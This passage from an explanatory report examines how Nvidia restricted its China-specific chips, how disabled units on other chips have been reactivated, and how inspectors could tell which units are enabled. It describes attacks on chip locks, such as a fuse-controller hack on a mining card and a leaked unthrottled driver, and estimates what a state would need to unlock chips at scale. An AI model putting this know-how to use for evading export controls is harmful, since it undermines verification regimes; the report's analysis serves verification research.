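| Laser fuse | Yes | After wafer testing, before packaging | A hole burnt in a metal link |
| Electrical fuse | Yes | From wafer testing onwards, until the maker locks the fuses | Displaced or broken material in a very small link |
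| Antifuse | Yes | From wafer testing onwards, until the maker locks the fuses | A tiny conducting spot in an insulating film |
| Connection left out of the package | Unless someone opens and alters the package | Packaging | A missing wire or part; the die is unchanged |
| Resistor on the board | No | Board assembly | Visible on the board; the die is unchanged |
| Signed firmware | No; the holder of the signing key can replace it | At each start-up, including after sale | None on the die |
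| Licence key | No; the maker intends to lift the limit | After sale | None in the disabled circuits |
| Unit removed from the design | Yes; there is nothing to switch on | Before the fab makes the masks | The unit is absent from the die |

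## What did Nvidia change in the chips it made for China?

Nvidia has said very little about which of these methods it used on its chips for China. The chips' specifications are better known, although several come from leaked benchmark results. These specifications show that Nvidia cut something different each time the US government changed what it measured.

The first limits, in 2022, covered a chip only if it was fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia slowed the links between chips. The 2023 rule was based on arithmetic speed alone, so Nvidia switched off compute units or slowed them down. A limit on memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip can read its memory) was added in 2025, and Nvidia reduced that too.

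| Chip for China | Unrestricted product | What Nvidia cut | What is public about the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | A100 | Link speed, from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second | Nvidia said nobody could program the chip past the limit |
| H800 | H100 | Link speed, by about half | Not disclosed |
| H20 | H100 | Units, from 132 to 78; matrix speed of each unit, by about three-quarters | Not disclosed |
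| RTX 4090D | RTX 4090 | Units, from 128 to 114 | Not disclosed |
| RTX 5090D | RTX 5090 | Advertised AI speed, from 3,352 to 2,375 trillion operations per second | An unsourced report of a firmware lock |
| RTX 5090D V2 | RTX 5090 | The same AI speed cut, and memory from 32 to 24 gigabytes | Four memory chips are missing from the board |
| RTX 6000D | RTX PRO 6000 | Units, from 188 to 156; memory, from 96 to 84 gigabytes | Not disclosed |
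| B30A (proposed) | B300 | Dies in the package, from two to one | The second die is absent |

As far as anyone outside Nvidia knows, none of these cuts changed the circuits printed on the die. A die image of any chip in the table would therefore match one of the unrestricted product.

### Slower links

Training a large model takes many chips, which constantly exchange intermediate results. Much of this traffic goes over NVLink, Nvidia's connection between neighbouring chips. On the A100, Nvidia's flagship before the H100, NVLink moved 600 gigabytes per second, the speed at which the 2022 limit began. The A800 moved 400 and could do the same jobs, according to Evenden's *Nvidia Creates New Supercomputer Chip For Chinese Market*. The A100 has 12 links of 50 gigabytes per second each, so Nvidia could have reached 400 by switching off four of them or by running all 12 at two-thirds speed.

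Nvidia told Reuters that the A800 met the U.S. export-control test and "cannot be programmed to exceed it". The wording follows the 2022 rule, which covered chips that could be programmed to reach 600 gigabytes per second as well as chips that already did.

A customer could check part of this claim by timing a transfer between two A800s, then trying every driver and setting that Nvidia supplies. If nothing pushed the speed above 400 gigabytes per second, ordinary users probably couldn't lift the limit. The test would not show whether Nvidia could lift it, which would be possible if the limit were set in signed firmware. Nvidia did not say in its statement how it imposed the limit, so outsiders had to trust that Nvidia couldn't lift it either.

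The H800 was the H100 with the same kind of cut to its link speed. When Reuters asked how the two differed, Nvidia replied only that its 800-series products complied with the rules. A source in the Chinese chip industry told Reuters that the H800's link speed was about half the H100's. The H100's links carry 900 gigabytes per second, so half would be 450. A speed of 400, like the A800's, would also fit "about half", so the true figure is probably between 400 and 450. Tom's Hardware converted "about half" to 300, but it seems to have halved the 600 in the export rule instead of the H100's 900.

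Nvidia apparently did not reduce the AI arithmetic speed of the A800 or H800, the China versions of the A100 and H100, which is why the 2023 rule covered them. The A100 performs 312 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,992. The H100's TPP is 15,824. Both exceed the rule's threshold of 4,800, and a slow link no longer exempted a chip.

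### Fewer units, and slower ones

The US government announced the new rule on 17 October 2023. By 9 November, Nvidia had samples of three replacement chips, the H20 and the smaller L20 and L2, according to Patel and colleagues, who expected mass production within a month. Designing and manufacturing a new die takes far longer than three weeks. Even if Nvidia saw the rule coming, the timing fits the explanation that it changed the settings on dies it already had.

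The H20's cut to 78 units explains only part of its low TPP, and the rest seems to come from the tensor cores alone. Wccftech lists the H20 at 44 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations per second, or about 0.56 trillion per unit. The H100 performs 67 trillion with 132 units, or about 0.51 trillion per unit. An H20 unit is therefore at least as fast as an H100 unit at ordinary arithmetic, but it multiplies matrices at about a quarter of the rate. Nvidia may have switched off three of the four tensor cores in each unit, or left all four on and made each one idle for three cycles out of four, and neither change would show in a photograph.

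General-purpose benchmarks show little of this restriction. In the Geekbench results that revealed the H20's unit count, the chip scored 248,992 points, 29% less than the 352,212 scored by an H100 with 132 units, but the H20's TPP is 85% lower. The test evidently makes little use of the tensor cores, so an inspector who relied on it would badly misjudge how the two chips compare for AI.

Nvidia also switched on parts of the H20 that it leaves off in the H100. The H100 has five memory stacks of 16 gigabytes each. The H20 has 96 gigabytes, so Nvidia evidently filled the sixth stack position. Wccftech lists 60 megabytes of cache for the H20, which is all the die has, compared with 50 for the H100.

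If those figures are right, they are further evidence against the idea that H20s are salvaged H100s. A die with one faulty memory controller or a defective section of cache could still become an H100, but not an H20, even though the H20 uses fewer than 60% as many compute units. The quantities were also large. Wccftech reported a price of about $12,000 per chip and a forecast of up to $12 billion in revenue from Nvidia's export-compliant products, which would mean up to a million chips if H20s made up all of that revenue.

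The H20's link speed is less firmly established, because the figure comes from a press report and not an Nvidia data sheet. Wccftech gives 900 gigabytes per second, the same as the H100. This is the most plausible figure. Nvidia had slowed the links on the H800, but link speed no longer counted under the 2023 rule, so it had no reason to slow them on the H20.

The RTX 4090D, a gaming card, is the simplest example of this kind of cut. Its die has 144 units. Nvidia enables 128 of them on the ordinary RTX 4090 and 114 on the Chinese card, which lowers TPP from about 5,300 to about 4,700. The 4,800 limit also applied to gaming cards, but the stricter density thresholds covered only data-centre chips, so Nvidia could comply by disabling 14 more units.

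### The RTX 5090D: the same units, slower matrices

In the next generation, Nvidia got under the same limit without switching off any more units. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090D V2 limits AI performance even more* compares the RTX 5090 with the RTX 5090D. Both use the GB202 die with 170 of its 192 units on, and both have the same clock speed, the same memory and the same ordinary computing speed of 104.8 trillion operations per second. They differ only in advertised AI speed, which is 29% lower on the 5090D, at 2,375 trillion operations per second compared with 3,352 trillion on the 5090.

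The reason for that particular number becomes clear when it is converted to TPP. Nvidia advertises the AI speed of these cards for 4-bit numbers, and it includes the doubling for sparse matrices, which the export rule ignores. The dense speed is therefore half the advertised one, and multiplying by 4 bits gives the TPP:

RTX 5090: 3,352 ÷ 2 × 4 = 6,704

RTX 5090D: 2,375 ÷ 2 × 4 = 4,750

The Chinese card's TPP is 50 points, or about 1%, below the limit. That was enough to avoid a licence only because it was a gaming card. Its 750-square-millimetre die gives it a performance density of about 6.3, and a data-centre chip that dense would have needed a licence once its TPP reached 1,600.

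The evidence that firmware imposes this limit is thin. In *Second best not good enough, says China*, Peddie writes that Nvidia "locked its AI compute throughput in firmware", but he gives no source and is describing the later V2 card, which has the same AI speed. The same article converts a price of ¥91,999 to $578 instead of roughly $13,000, so it may not have been checked carefully. A reader commenting at Tom's Hardware also suggested that signed firmware was involved, but was guessing about the V2's memory.

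It is still reasonable to suspect firmware, because the two cards have the same number of units and the same clock, so disabled units cannot explain the difference. But a fuse can record a speed limit as easily as a dead unit, and the chip's circuits could enforce that limit without firmware. Nvidia could also have combined fuses and firmware. A benchmark would give 2,375 in every case, so the mechanism matters only to someone who wants to remove the limit or has to be sure that nobody can.

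The RTX 6000D, Nvidia's cut-down version of the RTX PRO 6000 workstation card, also uses the GB202. It probably has a similar slowdown, although the reports describe it as a chip with fewer units. Wccftech's *NVIDIA RTX 6000D “Blackwell Pro For China” Tested* bases its unit count on another leaked Geekbench entry, which showed 156 units at 2,430 megahertz. The unrestricted card has 188 units and runs above 2,600 megahertz.

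Those cuts alone would not bring the card's TPP under 4,800. Wccftech lists the RTX PRO 6000 at 4,000 trillion AI operations per second, which works out to a TPP of 8,000. With 156 units and the lower clock, it would still be about 6,200. If the card had to stay under 4,800, Nvidia must have slowed its tensor cores as well. Nobody appears to have published a measurement that would settle this. If the inference is right, counting units is a poor guide to TPP even for a chip whose known restriction is a lower unit count.

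### Less memory

The RTX 5090D V2 replaced the 5090D in August 2025 at the same price of $2,299. According to Tom's Hardware, the V2 has 24 gigabytes of memory, down from 32, and a data path 384 bits wide, down from 512. The 5090D has 16 memory channels, each serving one memory chip. Only 12 channels are active on the V2, and its board has four empty pads where the other chips would go. Bandwidth falls from 1,792 to 1,344 gigabytes per second, just under the new limit of 1,400.

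This is the easiest of Nvidia's cuts to see on the finished card, but the die would look normal, with all 16 channels present.

Soldering four chips onto the empty pads is not especially difficult. Tom's Hardware's *Exploring the RTX Pro 6000D, Nvidia's China-only GPU* describes unrestricted RTX 5090s on the Chinese grey market with memory expanded to 80 or 128 gigabytes. The stronger barrier on the V2 is whatever keeps the four channels off inside the die, which Nvidia has not disclosed.

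For the RTX 6000D, the accounts of memory bandwidth conflict. Wccftech gives 1,568 gigabytes per second, and Tom's Hardware gives 1,398. The lower figure is more credible, because 1,568 would have broken the limit that the card existed to satisfy. The two accounts also differ less than they seem to. Wccftech inferred a 448-bit path from the card's 84 gigabytes and appears to have assumed that the memory runs at its usual 28 gigabits per second on each connection:

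448 × 28 ÷ 8 = 1,568

The same path gives 1,398 at just under 25 gigabits per second. So Nvidia probably removed two of the 16 channels and slowed the rest. If so, someone inspecting the board could see the missing channels but not the lower speed.

Chinese buyers showed little interest in the 6000D. It cost around $7,000, while grey-market 5090s sold for as little as $3,500 and did the same work faster.

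### One die where there had been two

The B30A would have been a much stronger chip. The B300, Nvidia's leading data-centre product when the B30A was under discussion in 2025, joins two large dies in one package, and the B30A would reportedly have contained only one. Tom's Hardware reported that it would have 144 gigabytes of HBM, half the B300's 288, and up to six times the H20's performance at twice the price. Six times the H20's TPP is about 14,000, close to an H100's, so Nvidia was not designing the B30A to stay under a threshold and would have needed permission from Washington to sell it.

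Leaving out a die is the most convenient restriction in the table for an inspector, because it leaves no dormant silicon in the package that a fuse or firmware update could reactivate. If both products use the same die, someone sampling at the fab could not tell whether a given die would be packaged alone or in a pair. But this would hardly matter for counting computing power, because a thousand dies provide about the same total either way.

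### What China can buy at the end of 2026

By late 2026 the US government was also letting some Chinese companies buy a full-speed chip, the H200. It succeeds the H100 and has the same GH100 die and the same TPP, but more and faster memory. Washington approved sales in May 2026 to a limited group of companies that includes Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia denies report it is rolling out China AI chip by year-end* (2026). As of August, deliveries had only recently begun. Each company may buy up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside the mainland, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026).

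Licensed H200s and older H20s can therefore both be in China legally. They use the same die, but the H200 has nearly seven times the computing power. Someone who found a GH100 die in a Chinese data centre could no longer infer that the chip was either a weak variant or contraband, because it could also be a licensed H200.

In May 2026, Peddie reports, Chinese customs told card makers and logistics companies that it would not approve imports of the 5090D V2, a weakened card. It gave no reason. Nvidia had designed the card solely for China, so the decision left the card with no legal market. The Chinese government had already told the country's largest technology companies in 2025 to stop buying Nvidia chips, which may explain some of the weak demand for the 6000D.

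China's government has treated the newest card differently. In September 2026 the industry ministry asked companies including ByteDance and Alibaba how many RTX PRO 5500s they planned to buy, according to The News International's *China weighs allowing ByteDance, Alibaba to purchase new Nvidia RTX Pro 5500* (2026). This workstation card also uses the GB202 die, and TechRadar's *The RTX PRO 5500 runs the exact same GB202 configuration* lists it with 170 streaming multiprocessors, the same number as the RTX 5090.

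Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA's Beastly RTX Pro 5500 Blackwell Packs 84GB GDDR7*, reports that the RTX Pro 5500 has 84 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 1,398 gigabytes per second, the same figures reported for the 6000D. PNY, which sells Nvidia cards, lists a 416-bit data path. Lilly points out that this would require a mix of memory chip sizes, and suggests that PNY may have meant 448. A typing error is the simpler explanation, because a 448-bit path with 28 chips of 3 gigabytes each gives exactly 84 gigabytes.

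The 5500's matrix speed matters more. If its 170 units ran at the 5090's full rate, its TPP would be about 6,700. The press describes the card as export-compliant, so unless the 4,800 TPP limit has changed, Nvidia has presumably slowed the tensor cores, as it did on the 5090D. How it did so is again unknown. Nvidia sells the card for workstations, a category exempt from the density thresholds, but the biggest orders come from companies that run data centres and want it mainly to answer users' requests with trained models.

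ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million of the cards at about $11,400 each, and total Chinese orders exceed six million, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources. One source said Nvidia could make at most three million worldwide in 2027. The Next Web's *ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent order $35bn of Nvidia chips, Reuters reports* (2026) adds that customers were to expect samples in December 2026 and commercial deliveries from the first quarter of 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order*, citing Bloomberg, puts early shipments at some tens of thousands over the next few months.

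Liu reported in *Nvidia Plots China Comeback With New AI Chip* that two Nvidia employees expected small shipments of another chip tailored for China by the end of 2026. The chip was reportedly a version of Nvidia's language processing unit (LPU), which works alongside other processors to speed up chatbot responses. According to AsiaOne's account of that report, Nvidia had changed the software so that the LPU could work with processors available in China. Nvidia responded that it had no China-specific LPU on its roadmap, so the RTX PRO 5500 is the newest chip for China that it acknowledges. If a firmware lock keeps that card under the export-control limit, Chinese companies could soon own millions of cards that the holder of Nvidia's signing key could make about 40% faster.

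## Have switched-off units been switched back on?

Switched-off units have been switched back on many times, though apparently not on any of the chips that Nvidia made for China. Owners have reactivated parts of cheap desktop processors, gaming cards and, in November 2026, a card with the same die as Nvidia's A100. Manufacturers have also lifted their own limits, usually for a fee and once by accident.

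### Desktop processors and gaming cards

The best-known case is the Phenom II, a desktop processor that AMD sold from 2009. Its die had four cores, but AMD also sold versions with only two or three switched on. Owners of the three-core version could often switch the fourth core back on by changing a setting in the BIOS, the firmware that starts a computer. According to Tom's Hardware's *Phenom II*, this made a $135 chip equal to a $190 one.

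The lock was in firmware and failed because of mistakes there, which TechPowerUp blamed on "sloppy" BIOS coding. TechPowerUp also reported that a similar trick restored two cores on another AMD processor, the Athlon X2 7750.

Not every dormant core worked. TechRadar's *How to unlock the Phenom's fourth core* said that success depended on the batch the chip came from, and AnandTech said that only some two-core Phenom IIs could become four-core chips. One hobbyist tried four chips and got the extra cores stable on two. These anecdotes don't give a reliable success rate.

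AMD soon blocked the unlocking with new microcode, low-level instructions that the BIOS loads into the processor. Tom's Hardware had a chip it knew could be unlocked, but could not unlock it on a fully updated Asus motherboard. Gigabyte, another motherboard maker, said that every BIOS built on AMD's latest code would block unlocking. Anyone who never updated the BIOS presumably kept the extra core. Each unlocked chip cost AMD up to $55 in lost revenue, though Tom's Hardware acknowledged that AMD might also have wanted to spare owners from unreliable cores.

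Owners have unlocked graphics cards too. TechPowerUp compared the Phenom II trick to an older one, in which owners used software alone to upgrade Nvidia's GeForce 6800 XT to higher models. In 2010, owners of AMD's Radeon HD 6950 switched on the last 2 of its 24 processing blocks by installing the firmware of the more expensive HD 6970. All these locks depended on software or settings that the owner could change.

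### A mining card with the A100's die

The CMP 170HX is much closer to the chips that matter for AI, because it uses the GA100, the die in the A100 and A800. Nvidia launched the card in 2021 for mining Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that people could earn at the time by running huge numbers of calculations. The GA100 has 128 compute units. The A100 uses 108 of them and the mining card only 70, according to Ernicke's *Nvidia-Mining-GPU*. One version of the card has 80 gigabytes of memory in the package, but Nvidia left only 8 usable.

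Enthusiasts removed these limits in two stages. By the summer of 2026, a free program could raise usable memory from 8 to 64 gigabytes without changing the hardware, Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia crypto mining GPUs hacked to restore locked-away VRAM*.

Nvidia had also slowed the card's arithmetic, but unlocking partly removed that limit. In *Cheaper way to go 1T vram(170hx + 4 sparks)*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a user gave test results for eight unlocked cards. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic ran about 32 times as fast as on a locked card. For 16-bit matrices, the cards averaged about 163 trillion operations per second. Seventy units at the A100's rate would have a theoretical peak of 202 trillion, and real programs rarely reach the peak, so the units were probably running at full speed. Work on 8-bit numbers was still restricted. It was almost four times slower than 16-bit work,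 whereas on an A100 it is twice as fast.

The disabled units were harder to recover, because Nvidia had recorded them in fuses. On 10 November 2026 a developer known as Kate published a hardware attack on the circuit that controls those fuses. Of the ten cards Kate tried it on, nine had all 80 gigabytes of memory working and the tenth had 64. Leong (2026), in *An $8 Hack Unleashes 80GB On NVIDIA's 8GB Mining GPU*, reports that an unlocked card has between 120 and 126 working units. So between 50 and 56 of the 58 units that Nvidia had switched off worked.

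Ernicke says that the changes to the fuses are permanent. Nobody can restore a blown fuse, so Kate presumably blew others that overrule it.

If we count its 70 units at the A100's full rate, the card's TPP is about 3,240. With 120 to 126 units, it would be between 5,550 and 5,820, above both the A100's 4,992 and the 4,800 limit in the 2023 export rule. Leong reports a 16-bit benchmark score about 18% higher than a normal A100's. Amir (2026), in *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX*, cautions that the claim of beating an A100 rests on a single benchmark. The gain is at least plausible, since 126 units are 17% more than the A100's 108.

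The result also supports the earlier estimate from defect rates that most of the disabled units on a heavily cut-down product have no defects. Tom's Hardware describes the mining cards as made from dies that weren't good enough for an A100. If so, the reactivated ones were probably not rejected for having too few working units, because they had more than an A100 needs, but they could still have fallen short on speed or power. Ernicke thinks the tests can't settle whether Nvidia disabled the units because of faults, to separate its products, or for both reasons. Ten cards are a small sample, and a unit that passes an enthusiast's tests might fail Nvidia's.

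### The driver that Nvidia released by mistake

In 2021 Nvidia broke one of its own locks. Miners were buying up gaming cards, so Nvidia launched the RTX 3060 that February with Ethereum mining limited to half speed. The limiter slowed only Ethereum mining and didn't switch off any units. Nvidia told reporters that the limiter was "not just a driver thing". According to Legit Reviews' *Mistake Enables Full GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining*, it relied on a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the card's own firmware.

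In March, Nvidia gave developers and Windows testers a new driver that lacked part of the limiter. Cards with this driver could mine at full speed. Nvidia withdrew the driver and said it had "inadvertently included code used for internal development".

Smith (2021) pointed out in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* that the withdrawal came too late. Copies were already circulating, and the driver had no expiry date. The card accepted the driver because its signature was genuine. Every earlier driver for the RTX 3060 had contained the limiter, so until then owners could not avoid it by installing an older one. The driver did less damage than it might have, because it was for Windows, while industrial miners mostly used Linux, and because some of the other checks still worked.

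A signature proves that a file came from the maker, but not that the maker meant to release it. A firmware limit therefore holds only while the maker keeps control of every signed file that lacks the limit. The maker probably has such a file, since its engineers need to test the chip at full speed. Before the RTX 5090D came out, HWCooling's *GeForce RTX 5090 gets Chinese D version, no performance reduction* predicted that a signed driver without the limit could leak again. This time, a state with intelligence services would be among those looking for it.

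### Makers that sell the unlock

Other companies have lifted their limits on purpose. In 2010 Intel sold an upgrade card with a code that switched on extra cache and Hyper-Threading in one cheap processor, the Pentium G6950. Hyper-Threading lets each core work on two tasks at once. Reviewers and enthusiasts hated the idea, and Intel quickly dropped it, according to TechRadar.

Intel tried again with On Demand, a licensing scheme for its Xeon server processors. The features for sale were mostly accelerators, circuits that speed up particular jobs such as encryption, compression and moving data. Customers could pay once to keep a feature on or pay by usage. Many server buyers resented paying extra for circuits already inside processors they had bought. Intel appears to have ended On Demand and has removed most of its documentation from the company website, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel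 quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative*.

IBM has had more success with mainframes, the large computers that banks and governments use. It has long shipped them with reserve processors, which it activates when the customer pays. The customer can buy the extra capacity permanently or rent it for a busy season or an emergency.

In these cases, the maker switched the circuits on by sending a code, and nobody had to break anything. Intel's commercial trouble should not reassure an inspector, because it came from customers' irritation at the price, not from any difficulty in switching the circuits on.

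### The chips made for China

No English-language report of a reactivated A800, H800, H20 or RTX 5090D seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Such a report is more likely to appear on a Chinese-language forum, so the lack of English-language reports doesn't show that nobody has reactivated one.

If owners could remove the H20's limits by changing a setting, as they could on the Phenom II, the news would probably have spread by now, so the lack of reports is some evidence that they can't. It is poor evidence against more difficult methods. The mining card was on the market for about five years before the public unlocks appeared. By then it cost about $250, so hobbyists could afford to ruin a few, which is less true of a $12,000 H20. A Chinese company that had unlocked thousands of H20s would also have good reason to keep quiet. The lack of reports doesn't show whether Nvidia could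 lift the limits itself, since Nvidia has had no reason to try.

The A800 looks the most vulnerable of the four. Lenovo Press lists link speed as its only difference from the A100, so it has the same die as the mining card and presumably the same weak fuse controller. Nobody has publicly used the attack to restore an A800's link speed, and Nvidia may have set that limit in some other way. Still, Nvidia's assurance that the chip "cannot be programmed to exceed" the export limit is harder to accept now than it was in 2022. The H20 uses a newer die, and the attack may not work on it.

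There is a little more evidence of a software limit on the RTX 5090D. According to Tom's Hardware's *China-tailored RTX 5090D has AI and cryptomining limiters*, a user of the Chinese forum Chiphell found that the driver seemed to impose a "three-second hard limit" when it detected cryptocurrency mining or a trained AI model running. Generative AI was apparently unaffected, which would be strange for a limit on AI, so the account needs confirming. If it is right, another careless driver release could remove the 5090D's limit too.

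Owners of the RTX 4090D could recover its lost performance without switching any units back on, by raising the power limit and running the chip faster. A clock speed about 12% higher makes up for the 14 missing units. Tom's Hardware also reported that second-hand sellers in China were offering A100s with 15% more units than the official product, or about 124. Someone may have reactivated the extra units, or Nvidia may have configured the chips that way originally, perhaps as samples.

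### Buyers and producers

Almost everyone who has switched units back on without the maker's help was a buyer. A buyer starts with a finished product and has to defeat the lock without knowing which dormant units work. These obstacles stopped many Phenom II owners. On the mining card, the attack can take one to 48 hours of repeated attempts, and a mistake can destroy the card.

A government that buys chips has far more resources than a hobbyist. In 2022 HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports* remarked that Nvidia "seems confident a nation state can't hack it". But *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, warned that makers don't usually design commercial chip security to withstand a well-resourced attacker who has the hardware in hand. It estimated that leading companies would need 18 months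 to four years to make the protection adequate.

The mining card gives a rough idea of what a determined buyer could do. Suppose a state owned 10,000 such cards and each took the full 48 hours. With 100 workbenches running day and night, the job would take 200 days, plus time for soldering. The equipment costs about $10 a bench. This kind of attack could therefore be practical on a large scale if a current AI chip had a similar weakness.

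If a state's own companies design the chip, make it and hold the signing keys, the state can bypass the limit without an attack by ordering them not to apply it. The companies can leave the fuses unblown on some chips, or sign a second version of the firmware without the restriction. They also have the test records, so they know which units work and can pick the best dies. Better security would not stop them, because they control the settings it protects.

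Most of the public record therefore concerns the easier case for an inspector, in which the buyer of the chips and the holder of the keys are in different countries. When Nvidia sells H20s to China, for example, the buyer has to steal the keys or break the lock. A treaty inspector visiting a country that makes its own AI chips could not rely on that separation.

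## Can an inspector tell which units are enabled?

An inspector can tell quite precisely which units are enabled if the chip is finished and the host allows the inspector to run it. *Dissecting How Die Scaling Breaks GPU Fine-grained Scheduling* describes test programs that assign every running compute unit to one of the die's eight clusters in under a minute. This is much harder with a bare die, because a unit looks the same whether it is enabled or disabled. The inspector has to find the fuses, read them and know what they mean, and the maker may not have written them yet.

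None of the four inspection methods in the table measures a chip's built capacity directly, because a picture includes faulty units and a load test misses units that are off.

| Examination | What it shows about built capacity | What it shows about enabled capacity | Equipment and time | Does the sample survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared imaging through the back of the die | Number and size of the units | Nothing | A modified $180 camera and infrared lamps; seconds per exposure | Yes |
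| Removing layers, then electron microscopy | The detailed layout | Fuse settings, for someone who has the maker's fuse map | A microscopy laboratory; days for the fuses, far longer for a whole large die | No |
| Asking the chip | Whatever the maker lets it report | Whatever the maker lets it report | A working computer; seconds | Yes |
| Running the chip under load | A lower limit | Which units run and how fast, with the current firmware | A working computer; minutes | Yes |

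### Looking through the back

Silicon blocks visible light but lets infrared through at wavelengths above about 1,000 nanometres. Packaging plants usually mount large chips face down, with the blank back of the die on top, so an infrared camera can photograph the circuits from behind. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023) demonstrates this on chips already soldered to circuit boards.

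The equipment can be cheap. Ordinary camera sensors detect a little infrared at these wavelengths without the filter that normally blocks it. Huang's blog, bunniestudios (2023), reports that a modified inspection camera costing about $180 works, whereas commercial tools cost six or seven figures.

Huang could resolve details down to about one micrometre. That is easily fine enough to count compute units, which can be millimetres across on AI chips, but too coarse for many fuses. The fuse cells on one recent microcontroller measure only 0.57 by 0.44 micrometres.

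Huang has since helped design a chip with this kind of inspection in mind. Bunniestudios' *Baochip-1x* explains that the die carries two alternative main processors, one from ARM and one based on an open design. Switching off one or the other makes two products from a single set of masks. An infrared picture would show both processors and look the same for either product.

Huang also hopes to combine infrared imaging with a laser that warms one spot on a powered chip. The heat slightly changes the chip's power consumption in a way that depends on the data stored at that spot. This might eventually let an inspector read a setting without destroying the chip, but it is still only a plan for Huang's cheap equipment.

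### Removing the layers

An electron microscope can resolve much finer detail, but only at the surface, so a laboratory has to remove whatever covers the layer it wants to see. *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, by Puschner, Moos and colleagues, tested how well such images reveal differences between a chip and its design. One team introduced 40 small discrepancies among 3.4 million logic cells on four chips. The other team milled and etched away the silicon from the back, photographed the lowest layer of circuits and used software to compare the images with the design files. It found 37 of the 40 discrepancies. All three misses were on the most advanced chip, made on a 28-nanometre process, where the software also raised 360 false alarms.

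Imaging took between 23 and 53 hours per chip, for areas of only 1 to 2 square millimetres. At the speed achieved on the 28-nanometre chip, one microscope would need about three and a half years to cover an H100's die, and the H100's circuits are finer still. A laboratory could use several microscopes, or examine one compute unit closely and the others coarsely, but this would still be an expensive way to count units that an infrared camera can count in an afternoon. Microscope imaging makes more sense for looking for hidden circuits or reading fuses.

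### Features that images have exposed

Die images have revealed parts that a maker had not mentioned. When Apple began selling the M1 Max laptop processor in late 2021, people studying die photographs noticed a strip along one edge that was missing from Apple's own pictures, according to HotHardware's *Potentially Beastly Apple M1 Quadra CPU Detailed In Chip Die Map Analysis*. They suspected that the strip was for connecting several dies. In December 2021, TechRadar's *Apple M1 Max chips could be stacked together* reported that Apple had said nothing about its plans for the strip.

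They were right, as Apple showed in March 2022 when it announced the M1 Ultra, which joins two M1 Max dies along that edge. TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart and sells its findings, had photographed the dormant strip without recognising it. It had labelled the strip as digital logic and learned what it did from the announcement, according to Dick James in *Apple Joins 3D-Fabric Portfolio with M1 Ultra?*.

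In 2021 AMD announced a desktop processor with 64 megabytes of extra cache memory bonded on top of the die. Semiconductor Digest reported that, after the announcement, TechInsights re-examined an existing processor, the Ryzen 5950X, and found about 23,000 sites for the vertical connections. The die carried a 2019 design date, so AMD had been preparing for stacking well before the announcement.

Once people knew what the connections looked like, they could spot them on a chip before the manufacturer announced a use for them. Fudzilla (2023) reported that an engineer, Tom Wassick, had used infrared imaging to find similar connection points on a Radeon 7900 XT graphics chip, although AMD had announced no graphics card with stacked cache. Wassick could not say whether AMD would use them for cache.

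Compute units should be easier to recognise than either of these features, because they are large and repetitive and an inspector would be looking for them. But recognising them doesn't show whether they are enabled. Apple's A12X and A12Z tablet processors have the same die, with eight graphics cores, and the same part number, according to TechInsights' *Is the Apple A12Z bionic SoC just the A12X renamed*. Apple enabled seven cores in the A12X and all eight in the A12Z. The photographs proved that the A12X had a spare core, but they don't show which chip has it switched off.

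### Which fuses leave a visible mark?

For settings stored in fuses, the inspector's chances depend heavily on the type of fuse. Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues (2025), in *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses*, compared the main types:

- Laser fuses are on the top metal layer and are large enough to read with an ordinary microscope, without removing any layers.
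- Blown metal fuses have a visible break. An electron microscope can show it once the laboratory has removed the layers above.
- The older electrical fuses, made of silicon with a metal compound on top, also show clearly in an electron microscope, because the heavy metal atoms look brighter than the silicon.
- Early antifuses, built between metal layers, show their broken insulator in cross-section.
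- Modern antifuses break down a film that can be as little as a nanometre thick. In an ordinary electron microscope, blown and unblown ones look the same.

A more powerful instrument, the transmission electron microscope, can image the broken film, but it needs a thin slice cut through each antifuse, which takes about a day and $3,000. At that rate, reading one bit for each of the GH100's 144 units would cost about $430,000, or somewhat less if neighbouring bits could share a slice.

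Electrical-contrast imaging is much faster than slicing or probing each bit, because one image can cover many bits. The laboratory strips the die down to the antifuses' contacts and scans them with a beam of positive ions. The charge can't drain through an unblown antifuse, so it builds up and the contact looks dark, while a blown antifuse lets the charge drain and its contact looks bright.

Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this on the RP2350, a cheap microcontroller from Raspberry Pi. Their paper, *RP2350 Hacking Challenge*, estimates that a skilled attacker would need one to two weeks to develop the process, then one to two days per chip, and perhaps another day to image every fuse. The ion-beam instrument costs several hundred thousand dollars, but a university laboratory rents one out for about $200 an hour. Raspberry Pi confirmed in *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking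 Challenge* that the attack works, though "painstakingly, and at significant expense".

The basic version of the method reads antifuses in pairs. A bright spot means that at least one of the two is blown, so 50 bright spots could mean anything from 50 to 100 blown antifuses. This is a serious problem for someone counting disabled units. The team thought it might be able to separate the pairs but had not done so. The team worked on a 40-nanometre chip, and a leading AI chip would be harder. If Nvidia uses TSMC's metal fuses in the H100, ordinary electron microscopy might be enough, but Nvidia hasn't said what it uses.

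### What do the bits mean?

An inspector who reads the fuses gets a pattern of ones and zeros, but then needs to know the order of the bits. On the RP2350, some columns are mirror images of others, and the row numbers run in opposite directions in the two halves of the array. Zonenberg and colleagues worked out the order by programming test chips with known values and finding where those values appeared.

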